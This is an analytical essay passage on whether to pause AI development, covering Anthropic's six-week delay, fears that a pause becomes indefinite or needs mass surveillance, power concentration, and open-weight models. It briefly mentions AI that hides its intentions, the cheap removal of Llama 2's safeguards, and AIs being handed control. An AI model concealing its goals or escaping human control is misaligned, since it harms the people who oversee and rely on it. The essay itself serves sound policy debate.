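Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and they could end up approving dangerous work. The halt might also come too late. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than you think.

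*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to track and forecast risk from the ability to restrain AI development when safety requires it. A pause triggered by a test needs both abilities. Antitrust law could prevent companies from agreeing to restrain development, but changing the law wouldn't improve the tests.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

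In November 2026 a leading company slowed down slightly on its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

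Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he does want to slow it down. Anthropic's delay resembles Irving's plan in some ways, since the company acted alone and chose its own terms, but it didn't make the delay conditional on what its rivals did.

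One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the company were using such a public statement as cover, someone would probably blow the whistle.

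Even if the six-week delay is entirely real, it may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, so most of the six weeks isn't lost, and the company probably gives up much less than six weeks of its lead. The estimate is based on a model of how AI research speeds itself up, not on observations, and it leaves out the benefit Amodei wanted, better security and alignment for the next model.

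The same forecasters expect more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei suggests that the law should start with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days while AI was rapidly taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. With 60 to 90 days, the delay would be about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. The forecasters stress that these estimates are very uncertain, but the estimates suggest that a rule about how companies use their models could delay automation more than a short halt in training would, without leaving large amounts of computing power idle.

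Mowshowitz responded to Amodei on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He calls the safety standard that Anthropic presents to the industry as a model "woefully inadequate", and doesn't think spreading it is worth a race to superintelligence. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways of slowing China down. If they're right, Belrose's fear that less careful countries will pull ahead is a good argument against a long unilateral pause but a weak one against a short one.

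## Would enforcing a pause concentrate power?

Enforcing a pause on every rival would require someone with the power to stop them, and critics worry about what else that person or body might do with it. Barnett argues that a pause could last much longer than planned, and that keeping one in force worldwide would eventually take something like a global police state. Pope argues that AI concentrates power by default, and that regulation can make this better or worse.

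### How a temporary pause could become indefinite

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. By advanced AI he meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

He saw three ways this could happen. Governments could pass an indefinite ban out of a fear like the one people now have of human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which later became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has barely grown since 1990.

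Some moratoriums end quickly. Barnett mentions the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research (combining genetic material from different organisms) and the 2014 halt to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Others have become law. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty, and many countries still ban human cloning.

Barnett thinks an AI pause would tend to last, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. If companies had to prove this before a pause could end, they might not manage it for decades. The hardware overhang would also grow every year, giving governments more and more reason to fear lifting the ban. One commenter instead expected AI to spread to the countries with the laxest rules until the others felt they had to resume. Barnett replied that he considered an indefinite pause plausible but not very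 likely.

Manheim made much the same objection to both Belrose and Barnett, that hardly anyone in the debate wanted the kind of pause the open letter proposed. Barnett answered that Elmore and the letter's many signatories seemed to want one, and that Yudkowsky had demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. Barnett didn't think it unreasonable to take people at their word.

Manheim proposed a moratorium leading to permanent oversight, with strong restrictions on any system that wasn't "pretty rigorously provably safe". Governments would allow particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe, much as countries can ban nuclear tests but still do the laboratory work that improves power plants. So Manheim doesn't want AI stopped for its own sake, and his policy is more sensible than stopping everything forever. But he can't promise that the moratorium would end, and if nobody could prove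 an advanced system safe within ten years, it would be an indefinite pause by Barnett's definition.

### Would it take a world government?

Barnett then argues that countries would have an incentive to break the agreement, because one that did might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have repeatedly failed to get rid of tax havens because a small country can gain so much by becoming one, and he expects the gains from AI to be far larger.

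Enforcement would also get harder as AI got cheaper. Barnett thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Suppose an international ban raised the price of computing by 1,000%, to eleven times its old level. Undoing that takes about three and a half halvings (log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5). At the historical rate of one every two to three years, hardware progress alone would do it in

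3.5 × 2 to 3 years ≈ 7 to 10 years

Algorithms may improve even faster. Barnett cites an estimate that in computer vision, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months. If that held for AI in general, hardware and algorithms together would cancel the price rise in about two years. To prevent this, governments would have to stop people from running small experiments and sharing ideas online, which Barnett thinks would take unprecedented monitoring and policing of speech. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around their neck.

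This argument has a gap. Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% is for a pause that delays advanced AI by more than ten years, but he says a police state would plausibly be necessary to sustain one for "more than a few decades", and he is uncertain even about that. A fifteen-year pause would count towards his estimate without needing a police state. His historical cases also suggest that countries can resist a technology for a long time under ordinary governments.

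Jeffrey Heninger developed this reply in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which he posted on the EA Forum in October 2023, a month after Barnett's essay. He had studied technologies that existing institutions held back for a long time. Geoengineering, for example, isn't explicitly illegal, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research. Heninger argues that countries that ignore international rules don't usually attract innovation. Copying an existing technology is much easier for them, because the designs and skills are available and the benefits are clear, so preventing an invention takes less control than preventing its spread.

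This is a good answer to the comparison with tax havens, since money moves to a lax country more easily than a research industry does. It works less well if the next generation of AI mostly needs more of what built the last one, because then a rogue country has little left to invent. In the comments, Barnett gave other reasons to think AI is harder to hold back than cloning. Once someone has trained a human-level AI, anyone can copy it. The chips also have uses nobody wants to ban, such as video games, and few people are disgusted by GPT-4.

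*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes a similar point about uranium, which some supporters of chip controls cite as a precedent. Uranium has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, so a government can monitor the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so controlling them means monitoring many more legitimate users. The fewer chips it takes to build something dangerous, the more intrusive that monitoring becomes. Inspecting a few huge data centres is far less intrusive than inspecting everyone's computer, but a long enough pause might require inspecting everyone's computer too.

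Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause if it really required totalitarianism. Barnett replied that an indefinite pause is either unachievable or very harmful, and that both are reasons not to campaign for one. That is fair, but we shouldn't count both reasons in full, because the more likely governments are to abandon a pause when enforcement becomes oppressive, the less likely the pause is to produce a lasting tyranny. The attempt could still do harm, especially if it involved a war with countries that refused to join.

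Barnett was "slightly baffled" that Stein-Perlman considered global totalitarianism extremely unlikely. He pointed out that about 26% of the world's people live in closed autocracies and that governments have grown enormously in two centuries. Societies have also merged into larger and larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international alliances, and Bostrom thinks the trend points towards a single world authority.

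Barnett's argument makes a world government more plausible, but it doesn't show how much a pause would add to the risk. He thinks societies have merged as economies grew, possibly because of that growth, and that AI will probably speed up growth. If so, continuing to develop AI would also bring a world government closer. He acknowledges a decent argument for preventing AI because it enables totalitarianism, but thinks building a totalitarian state to prevent it would be self-defeating.

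The worst case in Barnett's essay is a regime so stable that nobody ever builds advanced AI, though he doesn't find this particularly plausible. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* noted that a permanent regime would count as an existential risk even without a catastrophe, since the term covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in November 2026 that a stop is unlikely to last extremely long. If she is right, this worst case matters much less, though a pause could still outlast Barnett's ten years.

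### Pope's default

Pope first argues that AIs are easy to control. An employer can persuade, pay or threaten a worker, but can't reset the worker's memory and try a different approach. An AI developer chooses everything the system sees, sets the goal of its training and can test it in millions of situations. AIs also have no legal right to refuse. Pope expects research on controlling AIs to move much faster than research on controlling people, because experiments on AIs are cheap and can be repeated exactly.

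Pope's second premise is that bigger models trained on more data tend to be more capable, so the richest organizations build the best ones. Together, these premises imply that governments, companies and wealthy people will be able to turn money directly into "extremely loyal intelligence". Today even a dictator needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. Pope thinks that societies probably don't recover from centralization beyond a certain point, and that reaching that point may require AI no more capable than GPT-4. A government could already use such a model to read most of its citizens' messages and flag forbidden opinions.

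Running a model costs far less than training it, so once a model has learned a skill, its developer can offer that skill to many people cheaply. Pope considers this one of the most important limits on centralization, and he worries most about regulation that would weaken it by establishing long-lasting inequalities in who may use the best AI. He warns against a panel that must approve every new use of AI and can reject applications for vague reasons, because everyone would fight to control it. He would limit the panel to specific safety concerns, measured as objectively as possible.

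Pope is much less hostile to a pause than his essay's title suggests. He thinks pausing all the leading labs equally would very likely reduce centralization, because others could catch up, but pausing only half of them would probably increase it, because the rest could pull further ahead. He also thinks AI regulation may reduce centralization on average, since countries that are behind will probably regulate less strictly. He makes an exception for China, because it is close to the front and already very authoritarian.

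Belrose worries that a pause with gaps would let less careful developers catch up. Pope counts that as a benefit because he thinks it would spread power more widely. A pause that stopped these developers from catching up would avoid Belrose's problem but require more of the enforcement that worries Barnett. A critic can consistently fear both outcomes, but any one pause is unlikely to produce both in full.

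Pope's premise that AI concentrates power by default also counts against leaving AI alone, because an unregulated market would then lead towards a few very powerful owners. Pope would need a separate argument to show that a particular pause would make this worse, and he thinks a uniform pause would do the opposite.

### Mowshowitz's position, from other posts

Mowshowitz did not reply directly to Barnett or Pope in AI #31, the most likely place for such a reply. He called Pope "an unusually serious person" there, but he was not discussing centralization. His position on centralization has to be inferred from his remarks on other topics.

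Mowshowitz's clearest reply is in AI #31, where he was answering complaints about the quality of AI debates. He called concerns about the authoritarian implications of restricting AI "legitimate but massively overblown". He wrote that every restriction implies a willingness to send in people with guns, but he didn't see why restricting AI would need much more force than existing laws do. He thought letting everyone have powerful AI would have far worse authoritarian implications once people saw "what they have unleashed".

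A thought experiment in AI #32 helps explain this. The physicist Michael Nielsen had asked whether a motivated teenager with an all-knowing machine could destroy humanity within six months. Mowshowitz thought the answer was obviously yes. The programmer John Carmack asked what would happen if everyone else had such a machine too. Mowshowitz expected some people to ask their machines how to gain power and shut down the others. The best outcome he could describe in any detail was "some sort of singleton panopticon, or set of panopticons", meaning one or more authorities that watch everybody, and he asked what the superior alternative was.

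Barnett and Mowshowitz describe similar mass surveillance, but Barnett thinks it would result from trying to stop AI, and Mowshowitz from giving everyone AI. Both could be right. Mowshowitz's case is more speculative because he reasons from machines that know everything, which he admits are physically impossible.

Mowshowitz also underestimates how enforcement could grow. In AI #31 he discussed a proposal by Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, to forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same amount Barnett thought might one day be enough for human-level AI. Mowshowitz found the limit too low, since GPT-4 had already passed it, but noted the counterargument that any limit would have to fall over time. A falling limit would bring more and more computers under the law, as Barnett fears, and Mowshowitz doesn't explain why policing would stay close to current levels.

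Mowshowitz did not avoid centralization himself. Another Conjecture proposal would ban private systems above a computing threshold and let a single international organization do the more dangerous research. He called this kind of arrangement "first-best" if the threshold was well chosen. He thought the hard part was getting enough countries to agree and then running it competently.

### Open-weight models

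Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is the most direct way to keep a few actors from controlling AI, but Mowshowitz opposes it for powerful models because anyone can retrain them to remove their safeguards. He wrote in *AI #32* that releasing an open model means also releasing, within two days, a version that obeys any user. In *AI #30* he wrote that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 costs $800 and takes a few hours of work.

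Mowshowitz also argued that a developer can't recall a released model if it turns out to have dangerous abilities, and that everyone who has it will feel pressure to turn it into whatever competes best, including by letting it act with less human control. He admitted that a ban would be neither cheap nor easy to enforce, but noted that nobody seemed to have leaked the most important closed models so far, even though the labs lacked military-grade security.

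The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had argued for open models by comparing them to nuclear weapons. He said America used the bomb when it was the only country to have it, and now that many countries have it, no country uses it. Mowshowitz jokingly agreed, saying open models were about as safe as giving a nuclear weapon to everyone who wanted one. He did find a weakness in the argument, since deterrence has involved a handful of governments that can identify and threaten each other, and it might not work on millions of anonymous users.

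Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, accepted much of this but thought Mowshowitz was focusing on the wrong issue. In the comments on AI #32, he predicted that AI would advance so quickly at the end that open models would not matter much. He also expected people to lose enthusiasm for them after some clear cases of misuse. Any rule that limits the size of the models OpenAI can train also limits Meta and Mistral, a French company that publishes its weights. Campaigners could therefore ask for limits on training large models without bringing up openness. Singling out open models made them look like they were bullying underdogs.

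Mowshowitz answered that campaigners had to prepare before a crisis if they wanted to use it. He also thought open models needed stricter limits than closed ones. A limit strict enough for open models would be much harder to win if it applied to every company, he argued, and a looser one would leave open models too dangerous. He saw no sign that supporters of open models would ever compromise, but Ngo thought they were reasonable people who would change their minds as the danger became less abstract.

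Ngo has the better argument about a pause. A limit on training applies equally to open and closed developers, so it needn't give the closed ones a further advantage. Mowshowitz's extra restrictions would give them one, because the public would lose access to the weights of powerful models while the companies kept it. That may be worth accepting for safety, but it is the kind of long-lasting inequality Pope warned about.

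Alexander describes a later fight over the same issue in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Supporters of open models had published a letter. Nobody admitted to leading the other side, so some supporters suspected the AI safety community. Alexander calls this a reasonable inference, because open-weight AI is outside centralized control by design. Anthropic, the most notable company missing from the letter, said it supported open models that lacked dangerous capabilities. But the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's support might soon apply to very few of them.

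### One or many

By August 2026, Mowshowitz framed the problem in a way that gave the critics more credit. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he compared a world where one actor controls advanced AI with one where many do. A single actor doesn't have to worry about a more ruthless competitor and can keep some parts of life out of AI's hands even if that is inefficient, but this gives a specific group of people enormous power. With many actors, nobody is really deciding anything, because competition pushes each of them to hand more decisions to AIs until humans can no longer compete.

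"None of these decisions are good," Mowshowitz said. "All of them sound terrifying." He thought people tended to choose according to the danger they understood. In his view, those with a strong sense of how power corrupts choose against concentration and hope that superintelligence isn't real, without noticing that they have ruled out every solution to the problem of superintelligence. In December he wrote *Being Against Handoverism*, which opposes plans that let AIs take charge, so he doesn't accept rule by AIs as a way to avoid choosing which people should rule.

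Is "the alternative is worse" an answer to the centralization objection, then, or does it concede the point? Let *x* be the chance that AI destroys humanity, *t* the chance of a lasting tyranny, and *s* how bad the tyranny would be as a fraction of extinction. Leaving other costs aside, a pause is worth having if

*x*(no pause) − *x*(pause) > *s* × [*t*(pause) − *t*(no pause)]

In AI #31 Mowshowitz suggested that tyranny is *more* likely if everyone has powerful AI. If so, a pause would lower the chance of tyranny, and the objection becomes a reason for a pause. That would fully answer the objection, but he gave little evidence for it. In 2026 he treated concentrated power as a real drawback of the single-actor world. If a pause raises the chance of tyranny at all, he has to show that it lowers the risk from AI by enough to outweigh that.

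Suppose, for illustration, that a pause raises the chance of tyranny from 5% to 15%, and that tyranny is half as bad as extinction. To do more good than harm, the pause must then cut the risk of extinction by more than five percentage points. Alexander, who put that risk at about 20%, could easily believe that it would. Belrose put the risk from failed alignment at 1–2%, so by her estimate no pause could cut it that much. Barnett argues much the same without numbers. He agrees that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he doesn't think the evidence for a catastrophe is anywhere near strong enough.

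The comparison also depends on what the enforcer is allowed to do. An agency that inspects data centres and stops large training runs has a lot of power, but it doesn't have a superintelligence. An organization that stops everyone else and continues the research itself might end up with both. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to restraint, worries that many international versions of it would concentrate power and centralize AI development. He thinks this is especially likely if they allow safety research and later approval of new systems, which he thinks they probably should. So the features that would make a pause more useful and easier to end may also make it more dangerous.

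Mowshowitz drew a more modest conclusion from his dilemma, that people should slow down while they look for a better option. Asked when he would start campaigning for a global pause, he named two conditions. One was AI doing AI research on a large scale and improving itself, and the other was a biological or cyber threat that defenders couldn't beat by releasing better models first.

For the time being, Mowshowitz wanted to limit training runs and the computing power companies can use on unreleased models. He argued that merely delaying public releases would widen the gap between what the companies have and what everyone else can see. He would also hold developers strictly liable for serious harm their AIs do, and let them decide how to prevent it. Barnett had suggested compulsory liability insurance in 2023 as an alternative to a pause.
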